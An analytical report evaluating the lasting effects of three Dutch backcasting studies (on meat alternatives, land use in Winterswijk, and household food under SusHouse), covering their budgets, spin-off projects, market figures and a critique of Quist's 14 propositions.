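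Later ministers had other reasons to act. *Ministry leaves choice of vegetable or animal food to citizen* (Vakblad Voedingsindustrie) reported that Carola Schouten had announced a National Protein Strategy while leaving people free to choose what they ate. Ministerie van LNV (2022) traced such strategies to a 2018 European Union call, prompted by the vulnerability of world food supplies and Europe's dependence on imports. No one has shown a link from the 1990s study to that call.

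In 2023 the government set a target for plants to supply 50% of the protein that Dutch people eat by 2030. The target matches a suggestion from Profetas, but this is almost no evidence of influence, because half is the first round number that anyone would think of for such a target. Aiking and colleagues had suggested that consumers should ideally eat a third less protein, get another third from plants and the last third from extensively farmed animals. Read literally, that leaves equal amounts of plant and animal protein.

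The government is not on course to meet it. Wageningen University & Research's *Protein transition stalls* (2026) puts the plant share at 39% in 2025, practically unchanged since 2023. Nearly all Dutch supermarkets have set their own goals, mostly for plants to make up 60% of protein sales by 2030. Green Protein Alliance and ProVeg Nederland's *Eiweet Landelijke supermarkt eiwitverhouding 2025* (2026) reports a plant share of 42.6% for 2025, slightly lower than the year before and below the interim goal of 50%. *Kamervragen Groene kaart inzake een actieplan voor plantaardig voedsel* (2026), an internal agriculture ministry note from June, mentions a letter promised for the autumn that would explain the government's plans.

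Albert Heijn, which attended the study's consumer meetings some 30 years earlier, has one of the 60% goals. But the discount chain Aldi has the same goal, and so do chains that did not exist in the 1990s. Competition between supermarkets and pressure from campaigners explain the goals well enough without the study.

### Where the research went

Wageningen is still a centre of research on meat substitutes, which could look like a legacy of Profetas. Its best-known researcher in the field, Atze Jan van der Goot, leads a team working on new ways to process plant protein. In 2015 he presented a "vegetable steak" at the opening of a factory of the Vegetarian Butcher, a Dutch brand. According to the university's magazine, Resource (2015), he put soya concentrate and water between two cylinders, one turning inside the other, and used heat and rotation to create a meat-like structure.

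According to Wageningen University & Research's *Prof. Dr. Atze Jan van der Goot*, he worked at Unilever Research from 1996 and joined the university's Food Process Engineering group in 1999. This suggests two possible connections, since Unilever had helped to fund the study and Profetas started in 1999. But the Food Process Engineering group is not on Quist's list of those that took part in Profetas, and the steak used soya rather than peas. Colleagues may have passed on ideas, and the programme may have made the subject respectable at Wageningen, but neither is established.

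Academics did continue to use the findings of Profetas. *Understanding the protein transition* (Tziva, Negro and colleagues, 2020), which examines how the Dutch plant-based meat industry developed, cites Aiking's work from 2006. In her later doctoral thesis, *Transitions towards sustainable food systems* (2022), Tziva argues that researchers have put too much emphasis on radical innovations growing from the bottom up. For meat substitutes, she stresses changes made by users and gradual improvements to existing products. If she is right, comparatively little of the industry's growth came from radically new foods of the kind envisaged in the backcasting study. That would fit what one interviewee told Quist, that the small producers acted independently of the study.

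### The vision and the market

Meat alternatives missed the vision's first target, 5% of meat consumption by 2005. Quist put their share below 5% in the mid-2000s, and it is still below 5% about 20 years later. GFI Europe, which promotes alternatives to animal products, published the most recent figure in *Netherlands plant-based food retail market insights* (2025). Plant-based meat made up 4.6% of the volume of pre-packaged meat sold in Dutch shops in 2022 and 4.1% in 2024.

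The share would have to grow by about 23% a year to get from 4.1% in 2024 to 40% in 2035, or by about 15% a year to reach 40% in 2040. It is currently falling. GFI Europe's *Netherlands plant-based food retail market insights* (2026) has no market share for 2025, but sales volume fell by 10.7% that year, to 8.0 million kilograms.

These figures leave out restaurants and canteens, where sales of plant-based meat more than doubled between 2021 and 2023, and tofu, tempeh and seitan, whose sales are growing fast from a low base. But they also leave out loose meat from butchers and shop counters, so the share of all meat is probably lower than 4%.

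They may also miss the kind of product envisaged in the study, an ingredient in processed food. Supermarkets have recently introduced more hybrid products, in which plant protein replaces part of the meat. Green Protein Alliance and ProVeg Nederland found that foods combining animal and plant protein rose by 2.4 percentage points as a share of supermarket protein sales in 2025. However, some of that rise came from better data, and the group also includes ready meals, cakes and soups. Hybrids might eventually bring the market closer to the study's vision, but their sales are still far too small to make up the difference.

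Plants now supply 39% of protein, but that figure covers the whole diet, including bread, nuts and beans, which people ate long before the workshops. It therefore doesn't mean that the vision has nearly come true.

The condition behind the 40% estimate has not been met either. The researchers had expected the new foods to cost less to produce than meat, but in 2024 shoppers paid 35% more per kilogram for plant-based meat. GFI Europe's *What plant-based sales data can tell us about the Netherlands’ protein target* (2026) cites American taste tests in which consumers rated only 20 of 122 plant-based meat products at least as good as the animal version. Because most of the products are not yet as good as meat, the low share does not show that the researchers misjudged what people would do if they were.

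In 2022, Dutch shoppers bought more plant-based meat per person than shoppers in any of the 12 other European countries that GFI Europe compared. It would be a mistake to credit the study for this, given that Germans were spending more per person by 2024. The study's best-supported effects were on research, which is only distantly connected to what shoppers buy.

Meanwhile, meat sales in the Netherlands fell from 60.7 kilograms per person in 2011 to 50.9 in 2025. Shops sold only about 450 grams of plant-based meat per person in 2025, so substitutes can explain very little of the fall. Most of it must have come from people eating less meat without buying substitutes, the option some participants had wanted to discuss in the mid-1990s.

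## The Winterswijk land-use study and what followed it

The Multiple Sustainable Land-use study dealt with a region instead of a product. Between 1994 and 1997, its organisers explored whether farming, nature, recreation and water supply could share the same land. They worked the idea out for the countryside around Winterswijk, a municipality on the German border.

At the time, Dutch planners mostly kept these uses apart, setting land aside for nature and trying to move intensive livestock farms away from it. Under multiple land use, a single meadow might feed cows, grow wild flowers that attract walkers, and filter rainwater for a water company. Farmers could then earn more per hectare because they would have more than one kind of customer. The organisers started from everything people wanted from the region's land and treated farming as one use among several, which is different from adding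 a campsite or a cheese dairy to a farm.

The difficulty is payment. Dairies already pay for milk, but someone has to set up a way of paying for flowers and filtered rain.

### Why Winterswijk

The idea of multiple land use came up in January 1994, at a workshop on the future of food held by the Sustainable Technology Development programme. Twenty people from research, business and the ministries proposed four options, including sealed greenhouses with no emissions. The programme's office liked multiple land use partly because it let the office work with both the camp in Dutch farming that wanted larger, more efficient farms and the camp that wanted organic ones.

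In 1995 researchers compared Flevoland, an area of reclaimed land with arable and dairy farms, to the sandy east around Winterswijk, where small fields and woods lay among intensive livestock farms that had polluted the air, soil and water. They chose Winterswijk because people there were enthusiastic and ambitious, and because farmers, conservationists and others were already cooperating in an organisation, WCL Winterswijk.

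That was a sensible way to choose a pilot region, but it makes the study's effects harder to judge. WCL Winterswijk dates from 1994, when the agriculture ministry was funding 11 "valuable cultural landscapes". *Haalbaarheidsstudie Kleinschaligheidstoeslag in Winterswijk* (van Leeuwen and Faber, 2024), a feasibility study of paying farmers to keep small fields, reports that it had ample budgets for farming, nature, country estates and recreation. Winterswijk would therefore probably have tried some projects of this kind without backcasting.

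When the organisers proposed a larger project in October 1995, the agriculture ministry resisted for a time. Quist interprets this as established farming interests "fighting back", but he does not report the ministry's own reasons. The ministry was one of five that had started the programme, and senior officials at all five wanted it to succeed, which gave the study some institutional protection. The project manager, Oskar de Kuijer, also helped to resolve the objections. He worked for the programme's office, whereas well-known outsiders ran most of its other projects.

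De Kuijer was the study's vision champion, and he built its regional network mostly through individual conversations. In early 1996 the team interviewed eight senior people about what their organisations wanted from the land. Researchers from Leiden University mapped the answers and found that much of the area could combine five to ten uses. In April the team went back with the results and asked for money. The province of Gelderland, the energy company Nuon, the regional water company, several conservation groups and the local branch of Rabobank were willing to contribute.

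Organisations that paid could join a steering group, which began in November 1996 with 20 members. The group took formal charge of the project three months later, though De Kuijer's team still prepared and strongly influenced its decisions. The farmers' unions supported the idea, but many of their members at first did not. Ordinary farmers became involved much later than the organisations that represented them.

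The researchers concluded in 1997 that multiple land use, combined with new technology, could reduce the region's environmental burden by up to a factor of 10, short of the programme's goal of a factor of 20. They had designed three types of farm: one for nature and water, one for a country estate with recreation, and a large pig farm that would also supply energy. They also proposed nine projects. In July the steering group decided to continue, and the province agreed to coordinate the work if the other members stayed.

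### The eight projects

The agriculture minister praised the plans at a symposium in Winterswijk in late 1998, but the ministry gave the programme no budget of its own. The organisers had to apply to ordinary subsidy schemes for each project separately, and could not start until late 1999, two years after the province took over. They eventually found money for every project, though often less than they had wanted.

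| Project | Plan | Result | What stopped or limited it | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water at the Stortelersbeek | Farmers collect and filter rain for drinking water | Research and a detailed plan; nothing built | Doubts about payment and ownership of the water; a hesitant farmer in a key spot | €350,000 |
| Winterswijkse Poort | Farming with nature and recreation | A sketch of the area and plans for several farms; nothing carried out | Farmers' reluctance | Not given |
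| Mixed pastures and arable fields | Fodder crops with more wild plants and animals | 14 farmers tried it on selected fields | No expansion afterwards | €130,000 |
| Plantations | Fruit, nuts and mushrooms with timber and grazing | Eight farmers and landowners demonstrated it | No work on marketing | €230,000 |
| Manure and biomass | Compost and biogas | A tested process; no full-scale plant | Permits; an investment of €1–1.5 million | €250,000 |
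| Grass refinery | Animal feed, later a substitute for peat | A small pilot plant in Groningen, which did not last | Too little protein in the grass; cheap peat; a partner's withdrawal | €175,000 |
| Pig stable | 90% lower emissions and reuse of the pigs' heat | A design; the company Nutreco built a weaker version in Boxmeer | Swine fever; extra costs of €3–4 per pig | €200,000 |
| Communication | Spreading the results | A handbook, a computer model and an exchange group | None reported | Not given |

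The water project came closest to the original idea, but it failed over payment. *Waterconservering en multifunctioneel landgebruik ten behoeve van ondiepe waterwinning en natte natuur* (Van Walsum and Veldhuizen) modelled an area near Winterswijk to estimate how much water different combinations of land use and water management would save. Every scenario included a new reservoir. The organisers had these estimates, but they still needed a water company that would pay farmers for rain, and it was not clear who legally owned the rain. The regional company then merged with others to form Vitens, which no longer urgently needed a new source near Winterswijk.

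The pastures and plantations were easier because each farmer could take part on their own land. But the researchers who ran the plantation project did not study whether anyone would buy the nuts, fruit and mushrooms, and the pasture project did not include payments for looking after the landscape. The mixed fields were not doubled to more than 250 hectares as planned, but in late 2006 the farmers and estate owners got a grant to continue at the existing size.

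A local farmer was ready to invest in the pig stable, but the agriculture ministry at first refused to share the cost. Then swine fever broke out. The farmer decided against building, Nuon did not want the public to associate the company with pigs, and Nutreco chose a cheaper and less radical design for its own site. By the end of 2006 Nutreco had finished testing its stable and planned to sell some of the parts. Quist counts the Nutreco stable as a spin-off of the programme.

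The partner that withdrew from the grass refinery was Avebe, a potato starch cooperative that also tried to extract protein from grass after the meat study. The two efforts look like the same work, so Quist may have listed it under both cases.

Most of the large companies lost interest during the programme, while the farmers became keener. The steering group had recruited senior managers, who usually passed the work to staff in strategy or new business. The people who ran daily operations were never very committed. When Avebe went back to potato starch and Nuon turned to foreign markets, few people in either company defended the projects.

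*Meervoudig Duurzaam Landgebruik Winterswijk, kennisoverdracht en publiciteit* (Korevaar and van Loenen, 2003) lists the programme's reports, newsletters and articles from 1998 to 2002 in 32 pages.

### What it cost

The province contributed about €5 million in money and staff time, and the research programme at Wageningen cost about €2.5 million. The six known project budgets add €1.3 million, for a total of €8.8 million. This total probably counts some of the money more than once, because research was part of every project and a third of the research money came from sources other than the agriculture ministry, including organisations that took part in the programme.

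Suppose that the province's contribution paid for that third and for all six projects. The total is then the province's €5 million plus the ministry's two thirds of the research budget:

5.0 + (2/3 × 2.5) ≈ €6.7 million

The real figure is probably between €6.7 million and €8.8 million, but much less than that was new money. The ministry took its share from existing research budgets, and the province would have employed many of the same staff anyway. Quist does not separate the province's cash from its staff time, so it is impossible to say how much extra money the study brought to Winterswijk.

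### Plans and practices that changed

The changed decision with the strongest evidence is a land-use plan for the eastern part of Winterswijk. Outbreaks of swine fever in the 1990s had led parliament to pass a law on reorganising the countryside in the five provinces with intensive livestock farming, originally to concentrate that farming in fewer places. When Winterswijk had to draw up its plan, the municipality and its partners repeated the study's backcasting method for the surrounding area. They then wrote rules that encouraged multiple land use, whereas such plans usually only made farming less intensive.

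This reaches the fifth level of effect, a changed decision. The law required Winterswijk to have a plan, but without the study that plan would probably have been more conventional. I would treat this finding with some caution, because one of Quist's two interviewees on this point was De Kuijer, whose consultancy had helped with the planning. The rules also only made mixed use easier, and farmers still needed a reason to adopt it.

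There is less evidence about the water company, Vitens. Two interviewees told Quist that it was applying the principles of multiple land use when it developed new water sources. The closest thing to an example is a scheme outside Zwolle, where a fund was to pay for joint work that would give Vitens the water quality it wanted. A change in Vitens's standard practice could matter more than all eight projects, since the company supplies the north and east of the country. But Quist cites no company policy or contract that would confirm such a change.

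The regional water board moved the idea of natural filtration to the Lankheet estate near Haaksbergen, where it filtered water through reeds before letting it flow into a nature reserve. The pilot cost €4 million, more than ten times the budget of the failed Stortelersbeek project, and the European Union paid half. The water board used some of the programme's knowledge and expected to continue after the test. When Quist finished his work, Lankheet was still at the fourth level, a funded demonstration.

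The province applied what it had learned to other rural areas, such as a veal-farming district in the northern Veluwe. It also concluded that a programme this large and complicated needed the national government as a partner. After the programme ended, the province was willing to pay for some further activities, but people in Winterswijk had to propose them.

Researchers at the agricultural research institute in Wageningen came to involve farmers and other outsiders more often, but multifunctional farming remained a minor part of the institute's work. Some researchers who liked the programme later moved into senior posts at the agriculture ministry, which was becoming more interested in combining land uses. Quist attributes that interest mainly to a much wider debate about Dutch farming. People in national networks on land use were less impressed with the programme and felt that researchers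 had imposed it on the region.

### Reuse in other regions

De Kuijer and another researcher from the study founded a consultancy, KDO, and turned the study's method into a handbook. Habiforum, a Dutch programme on innovative land use, paid for the work. KDO then helped develop visions for the land along the IJssel near Zwolle, for Wierden in the province of Overijssel, and for the Noordwaard, a farming area beside a river in the west.

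The method clearly spread because of the study, but how much difference the method made in each place is less clear. A consultancy has good reason to offer the method it knows, and its clients already had a planning problem and a budget. Some would presumably have otherwise hired someone else to run a different kind of workshop.

In the extreme case, the Noordwaard, the government planned to spend about €300 million on letting the river flood farmland from time to time. Quist includes this sum in his inventory. It is more than 30 times the cost of the whole Winterswijk programme, so flood protection would make up almost all of the inventory's total. The government wanted to keep people safe from the river and would have paid for that without the study. At most, KDO's work affected how farmers and residents took part in planning the area and what else the land would be used for.

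There is better evidence for a much smaller effect. The National Council for Agricultural Research used the study's list of critical technologies as the starting point for several research projects, on subjects such as manure processing and sensors. The projects cost about €200,000. The work stopped after late 1999, when the council became a different organisation with other priorities.

Wageningen researchers also used backcasting to plan research on livestock and crops, but Quist found no evidence that they had taken the method from the land-use study. The wider Sustainable Technology Development programme had inspired them.

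### Winterswijk today

WCL Winterswijk still exists, although national funding for the 11 landscapes ended in 2002. Van Leeuwen and Faber report that it is the only one of the foundations to have continued after 2005. *30 jaar Waardevol Cultuur Landschap Winterswijk*, the programme for its anniversary in September 2024, included visits to a vineyard, a goat's cheese farm and a dairy farm that makes ice cream. The foundation's survival can't count as an effect of the study, since the foundation was one of the reasons for choosing the region. The farms in the programme also look more like ordinary farms with a second business than examples of the multiple land use in the study's vision.

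The most likely lasting effect is a payment scheme. In early 2007 some of the farmers and estate owners from the pasture and plantation projects began working on a fund to pay for landscape and water services. *Experiences with ecosystem services on farms* (Korevaar and Geerts, 2012) describes how the fund developed. Farmers earned points for different activities, with more for those that mattered most to the landscape or the community, and received a fixed sum per point. The local community launched a countryside fund in December 2008. In 2011 the region became a test area for reform of the EU's farm subsidies, and 97 farmers joined, compared with 14 in the original pasture project.

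The people, the subject and the dates all fit a link between the study and the fund. Korevaar had also worked on the Winterswijk programme, which strengthens the link but means that much of the evidence for it comes from one researcher. Other explanations are possible, since several Dutch regions already had landscape funds by 2006 and WCL Winterswijk could easily have started one without the study. A reasonable guess is that a similar fund had an even chance of existing by 2010 anyway.

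The EU test, which ran until 2013, paid farmers extra for keeping small fields, from €50 per hectare for fields of two to three hectares up to €400 per hectare for those under half a hectare. The national scheme that started in 2016 did not include these payments. It helps pay for maintaining hedges and wooded banks, but farmers get nothing for the extra cost of working around them, which earlier studies estimated at 7 to 10%. The maintenance money covers only about 45 of the 780 hectares of hedges, wooded banks and similar features in Winterswijk.

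In 2024 van Leeuwen and Faber therefore recommended a payment for small fields again, modelled on the old test. They estimated that covering every field under three hectares would cost up to €2.2 million. The municipality and the province liked the idea, but lawyers still had to check it against state aid rules. About 27 years after the steering group decided to continue, Winterswijk was still looking for funding to pay farmers for the landscape.

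EU CAP Network's *Extensification Winterswijk* describes a newer project with a different emphasis and a budget of about €2.56 million for less intensive farming, three quarters of it from Dutch public funds. The project's listed aims are organic farming, lower nutrient losses and better management of soil, water and air. These are general goals of European farm policy, so there is no particular reason to trace the project back to the 1990s.

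The study's two scenarios described the region in 2020, and one aimed to restore the traditional landscape. Aerial photographs show that the landscape slowly thinned out instead. Between 2008 and 2019, 4,754 trees disappeared and 3,566 new ones appeared. The share of fields smaller than two hectares fell from 59% in 2008 to 52% in 2022. Winterswijk has kept more of its small fields than most of the country, but van Leeuwen and Faber attribute this partly to large landowners who long ago refused to let their tenants change anything.

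The vision also depended on having farmers to look after the land. By 2022 Winterswijk had about 140 full-time farmers, 85 of them with dairy herds, and around 40 of the dairy farmers were expected to stop.

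## The household food study that led to almost nothing

The remaining case, which Quist ran himself from 1998 to 2000, explored how Dutch households could shop, cook and eat with a twentieth of the environmental impact by 2050. It was part of SusHouse (Strategies towards the Sustainable Household), a European project that received about €2 million from the EU. *The SusHouse Methodology* (Vergragt and Green, 2001) lists the project's three subjects as clothing care, food, and the heating, cooling and lighting of homes. Research groups in five countries carried out nine studies using the same method.

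The EU was paying mainly for that method. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the main results would be scenarios, comparisons between countries and a tested methodology. Vergragt, who coordinated SusHouse, told Quist that the EU did not accept follow-up as a core objective of a research project and would not fund it. The official method stopped short of implementation partly for this reason and partly because of the difficulty. The researchers still wanted follow-up and designed the second round of workshops to produce it.

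### Two workshops and three visions

Quist's team began by interviewing 31 people from companies, public interest groups, government and research. In November 1998, 17 or 18 people (Quist gives both figures) came to a one-day workshop on how to eat sustainably in 2050. They included staff from Unilever, Philips, the kitchen manufacturer Atag, the environment ministry and an association of rural women. The organisers wanted ideas rather than arguments about how to define the problem, and by the end of the day the participants had sorted theirs into five rough scenarios. The researchers turned these into three visions:

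- **Intelligent Cooking and Storing:** a busy household has a high-tech kitchen that orders food, receives it through an "intelligent front door" and cooks it according to a chip in the packaging.
- **Super-Rant:** a neighbourhood centre combines supermarket and restaurant, so many people keep only a microwave, a kettle and a small fridge at home.
- **Local and Green:** people grow much of their own food and buy the rest in season from nearby growers and shops, while environmental costs make imports expensive.

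The researchers estimated that Intelligent Cooking and Storing and Local and Green could both reduce environmental impact considerably. Super-Rant would actually increase energy use if its kitchens performed like existing restaurants. In three small focus groups, consumers liked Local and Green best and criticised Super-Rant most, but the great majority preferred the way they already lived. (One group consisted of doctoral researchers in industrial design at Delft, so these results are only a rough guide.)

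In January 2000, 22 people came to the second workshop, and about 60% of them had also been to the first. They assessed the visions in the morning. In the afternoon they split into one group per vision, and each group worked backwards from its vision and drafted proposals.

On average, participants rated both workshops positively. They had a great deal of influence, since the visions came from their ideas and the proposals from their discussions. Some also changed their minds about the problem. Environmental researchers often recommended replacing products with services, but in the study's figures, eating out had a considerably higher impact than eating at home. Catering therefore looked like a better place to seek improvements than many had assumed, and replacing home cooking with it looked less desirable.

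Quist counts this as higher-order learning, but found no sign that participants had changed their views together. Each vision had its own supporters, and people tended to favour the one that contained most of their own ideas. Some had no favourite and took part because the subject interested them.

### Three applications

Three funding proposals came out of the study.

| Subject | Main partners | Submitted to | Amount | Result |
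|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliances for cooking meat alternatives at home | TNO Kathalys, Philips, Boekos | EET, a government programme for radical environmental innovation | Not given | Refused |
| Matching sustainable kitchens with sustainable food chains | Boekos, TNO Kathalys, universities in Delft and Wageningen, the environmental group Small Earth | 2000 contest run by NIDO, a Dutch sustainability organisation | €450,000 | Refused; only the winner got money |
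| Sustainable catering and eating out | Delft, TNO Kathalys, the agricultural economics institute LEI, the national board for hotels and catering | NIDO's 2001 contest | €450,000 | Nominated and given some money to develop the plan, then refused |

The first two began at the 1998 workshop, where the research manager of Boekos, the producer of meat alternatives, met the manager of TNO Kathalys, an institute for sustainable product development. They saw an opportunity to work together, which led about a year later to a workshop for makers of kitchen equipment. The Boekos manager also used the SusHouse workshops to find partners for the NIDO application.

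The household study probably led to this partnership, but it explains less of the interest behind it, since Boekos already knew about the meat study. Both applications are also listed among the meat study's effects, so an evaluator who added up the two lists would count them twice.

The catering proposal is more clearly a result of the household study, but the study's own organisers wrote it. Quist was one of the two authors, so he later evaluated the failure of his own application. The proposal grew out of Super-Rant, the vision with the worst environmental results, because those results had shown how much catering could be improved. It kept the food services and largely dropped the idea of neighbours eating together.

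Nobody made a proposal based on Local and Green, the consumers' favourite. Quist does not explain why, but it's hard to see which company would have paid for people to grow their own vegetables. Intelligent Cooking and Storing, which participants thought was closest to where the market was already heading, led to two proposals.

None of the alliances survived the rejection of its proposal. The partners had contributed working time to write the proposals but did not fund the projects, and Quist reports no attempt to submit the same plan elsewhere. Boekos's new owner ended its work on meat alternatives in 2001. LEI's cooperation with Delft stopped after the catering proposal failed, though a graduate student continued part of that work with Deli XL, a supplier to restaurants, and produced some scenarios for sustainable eating out. The study therefore got no further than the third level of effect,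 networks and proposals.

Atag might have taken the ideas further. It was leading a project on environmentally sound kitchen equipment, with EET funding and TNO Kathalys as a partner, and hoped the workshops would supply ideas for it. But Atag made heavy losses in 1999 and a competitor, Etna, took it over. Both the kitchen project and Atag's part in the study ended soon afterwards.

### An inspired ministry

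The environment ministry sent people to the workshops, and Quist's team met its officials again afterwards. During the study, the ministry commissioned separate research on how consumers could reduce the environmental impact of their food. Some of that research's recommendations matched the household study's results, especially on eating out. But an official told Quist that the ministry had not used the household study's results in its analysis or its policy agenda, though they had been "a source of inspiration".

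This is very weak evidence of an effect. An official has little reason to tell a researcher that his study was useless, and "inspiration" is too vague to count as a changed view. Quist would have needed the official to name something that the ministry saw differently because of the study. The matching recommendations are also weak evidence, since two groups of researchers looking at the same food system at the same time could easily have reached them independently.

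Using the results might not have made much difference. The ministry's own research led to a policy agenda on sustainable food consumption, but the agenda had no lasting follow-up at the ministry. The ministry was shifting its attention to climate change and long-term transitions, and it handed the topic of food to the agriculture ministry, which was more interested in supply chains than in what people ate.

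Quist found only one other use outside research and business. Milieu Centraal, an organisation that gives consumers environmental information, used some of the study's data.

### Britain, Hungary and a laundry

SusHouse teams in Britain and Hungary also ran food studies. Both studies had some later effects, mostly on the work of the researchers who organised them.

The British team, at the Manchester School of Management, later received money from the Economic and Social Research Council to study the future of particular foods, including peas, yoghurt and chicken. Its leader also helped write the food section of an international research plan, although it came out in 1999, before SusHouse had finished. The team offered companies from its workshops a lighter version of the method for developing new business, but none took it up. The team reported no other spin-offs, but nobody had looked for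 them systematically.

In Hungary, participants particularly appreciated being involved, which was new there. The researchers developed several proposals and used the approach again in projects on the country's regions and its future in the EU. Quist could not establish whether anyone outside the research group played much part in these.

The Dutch clothing study did slightly better than the food study in Quist's rough scoring, with a plus instead of a minus. Its best-documented spin-off, described by Vergragt, was the Wash-In, a design student's plan for a laundry that would also repair, recolour and resell clothes. The plan stalled because it fit no existing funding scheme and because no partner was keen enough to take the lead, so each waited for the others. Vergragt concluded that the jump from the SusHouse workshops to implementation was "very large".

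The method itself lasted better. Researchers applied it to industrial paint in the Netherlands and Portugal, and teachers used SusHouse material at Delft and at Britain's Open University. The EU had asked for a tested method, and by that standard SusHouse was reasonably successful.

### Design, budget or luck

The household study shows that a good workshop evaluation is a poor guide to later effects. People can enjoy a workshop, learn from it and recognise their own ideas in the result without having any money to act on it. *Sustainable Innovation Backcasting and Participatory Decision Making* (Pesch and Quist, 2010) describes the general problem of passing on what a small group learns to people who were not there. It adds that the participants with enough influence to do this are usually those who depend most on existing arrangements.

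Still, it would be too quick to conclude that the study was badly designed, because three refusals are not many. Suppose (the number is invented) that a good proposal had a one in five chance in each contest. The chance that all three would fail is then:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

So a study that produced three good proposals would end up with nothing about half the time.

A single success would also have made the household study look like a bargain compared with the other cases. Quist puts the study's budget at about €100,000 in one chapter and €200,000 in another. (The higher figure is close to a ninth of the SusHouse budget, so it may include a share of the work on methods.) The meat study cost about €2 million. Its largest research follow-up, Profetas, attracted about €1.5 million according to Quist's summary, though his list of funders adds up to €1.3 million. That is 65 to 75 cents for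 every euro spent on the meat study. One grant of €450,000 would have brought the household study between €2.25 and €4.50 for every euro spent. These are gross amounts, and a research grant would not have meant that any company or ministry had changed a decision.

The household partners gave up so easily because little held their alliances together, not because of bad luck. The scientists behind Profetas, by contrast, had spent years getting their proposal through several rounds of review. Participants in the household study had given an interview, two days and perhaps a completed questionnaire, and the organisers had not asked them for any clear commitment. With three visions and about 20 people at each workshop, each vision had only a handful of potential supporters. Quist could not promote any vision because he had to stay neutral as the organiser, and he had not planned separate meetings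 for the people most interested in each one.

The choice of subject made this worse, because feeding a household involves farmers, food companies, supermarkets, appliance makers and caterers, and none of them had an obvious reason to act first. The Wash-In had the same trouble with a much narrower subject.

The small budget probably mattered mostly because it limited the study's design. More money could have paid for meetings between the workshops and for someone to keep working on the proposals after a refusal. But the EU would not have paid for follow-up even with a larger grant, so the extra money might only have paid for more analysis.

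The British organisers used the same method and won research money, but the companies did nothing. This suggests that the Dutch team could well have won a grant with the same method and better luck. It also suggests that companies' lack of interest had more to do with the design than with the Dutch contests. The comparison is rough, since the British researchers might have won their grant without SusHouse.

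It is therefore most likely that the study lost a funded research programme through bad luck, and that its design made changes in companies and ministries unlikely whatever the juries decided. Atag's losses and the ministry's change of priorities reduced the chances further.

The juries' reports would be the best test of this. If they show that the proposals came close to winning, luck becomes a better explanation. Luiten, of TNO, suggested to Quist that the proposals may have failed because they were fragmented and not very coherent. If the juries said the same, the proposals themselves would be at fault, and perhaps also the alliances, for having formed too quickly. Quist did not examine the quality of the proposals, and he lists no interviews with anyone at EET or NIDO about why they were rejected.

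Evidence from inside the companies would help show whether so little followed because of bad luck or because the companies lacked interest. If the managers at Philips or Boekos asked their own boards for money and nearly got it, the workshops created more commitment than the outcome suggests. If they never asked, winning a grant competition would probably have produced a research project that ended with the grant.

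An evaluator would need more studies to separate the effects of the household study's design from those of its budget. They could start by tracing all nine SusHouse studies, which shared a method but faced different funders and companies. If companies did nothing in any of the five countries, bad luck would be a poor explanation. The evaluator would then need to compare cheap studies built around one vision and a committed partner with expensive ones that kept several visions open. If the cheap, focused studies regularly led to funded work, the household study's budget was not what held it back.

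## Which features went with lasting effects, and how far three cases can show it

The household study differed from the other two in almost every way that could explain why so little came of it. Quist compared the three studies feature by feature:

| | Meat alternatives | Land use | Household food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | About €2 million | About €2 million | About €200,000 |
| People involved | 100–150 | 100–150 | 40–50 |
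| Visions | One | One | Three |
| Senior backing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vision champions | Two | Two | None |
| Co-funding by participants | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main focus | Follow-up | Follow-up | Academic results and methods |
| Influence on the content | High for small groups, low to moderate for most | High for small groups, low to moderate for most | High for everyone |
| Higher-order learning by individuals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
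| Shared learning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Follow-up and spin-off | Substantial | Substantial | Very limited |

The two successful studies share nearly all of the features in this table, and the household study has almost none of them. Any one feature could have made the difference, or several together, or something not in the table. The table therefore doesn't show that a planner would get lasting effects by spending €2 million, choosing one vision, finding a champion and getting senior officials' support.

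### The 14 propositions

Quist drew up 14 propositions from earlier research and checked them against the cases. Twelve link a feature of a study to the amount of follow-up and spin-off, and two link a feature to higher-order learning. He judged nine confirmed, four undecided and one rejected. The last column below adds whether the household study differed from the other two on that feature, because the cases can't test a proposition if they don't differ.

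| Proposition | Verdict | Did the household study differ? |
|---|---|---|
| More influence on the content leads to more follow-up | Undecided | Yes, in the opposite direction |
| More influence on how the study is run leads to more follow-up | Rejected | No, low in all three |
| Contributing money or expertise, beyond attending, leads to more follow-up | Confirmed | Yes |
| A wider mix of participants leads to more higher-order learning | Undecided | No, wide in all three |
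| Greater involvement leads to more higher-order learning | Confirmed | Yes |
| More higher-order learning leads to more follow-up | Undecided | Partly |
| More shared learning leads to more follow-up | Confirmed | Yes |
| A vision with strong guidance and orientation leads to more follow-up | Confirmed | Yes |
| Several visions lead to less follow-up than one | Confirmed | Yes |
| A stable vision leads to more follow-up | Confirmed | Not included |
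| A flexible vision leads to more follow-up | Confirmed | Not included |
| Institutional protection leads to more follow-up | Confirmed | Yes |
| A vision champion leads to more follow-up | Confirmed | Yes |
| Keeping closer to the five-step method leads to more follow-up | Undecided | No, close in all three |

Nine confirmations out of 14 is less impressive than it sounds. Two of them, on stable and flexible visions, seem to conflict, and Quist had thought it unlikely that both would hold. He left out the household study, whose visions had faded too soon, and confirmed both propositions because the visions in the successful studies kept a stable core while people adjusted the details. It is hard to imagine a long-lasting vision that could not be described this way, so neither proposition was at much risk of failing.

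Another confirmed proposition is about learning, which leaves six that link a feature to later effects. All six rest on the same contrast between two successes and one failure, so together they count as a single observation.

Quist's verdicts on participants' influence look the wrong way round. Participants had little influence on how any of the three studies was run, so the cases cannot show what more influence would do, only that a study can have lasting effects without it. Participants' influence on the content did vary, and the study that gave it to everyone had the least effect. By the standard Quist applied to champions and senior backing, this counts against the proposition that influence on content helps, but he left it undecided because small groups had been very influential in the successful studies.

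The scores for guidance and orientation are not fully independent evidence either. The orientation score depends partly on whether a vision attracted people and money, which is how follow-up begins. Quist also gave the household visions lower scores on several indicators because participants had spent little time on the study, so he counted the same weakness more than once.

### What was not needed, and what was not enough

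Three cases can refute a simple rule more easily than they can establish one. A feature is not necessary for lasting effects if a study had such effects without it, and it is not sufficient if a study had the feature but no lasting effects. The more surprising results are refutations of this kind.

Lasting effects did not require every participant to have influence. In the meat study, a handful of scientists and research managers whom the organisers interviewed at the start had the most say. In the land-use study, small groups had a strong say at four points: the workshop where the idea came up, the interviews before the choice of Winterswijk, the two rounds of interviews in the region, and the steering group's decision to continue. Everyone else mostly had to work with what others had already settled.

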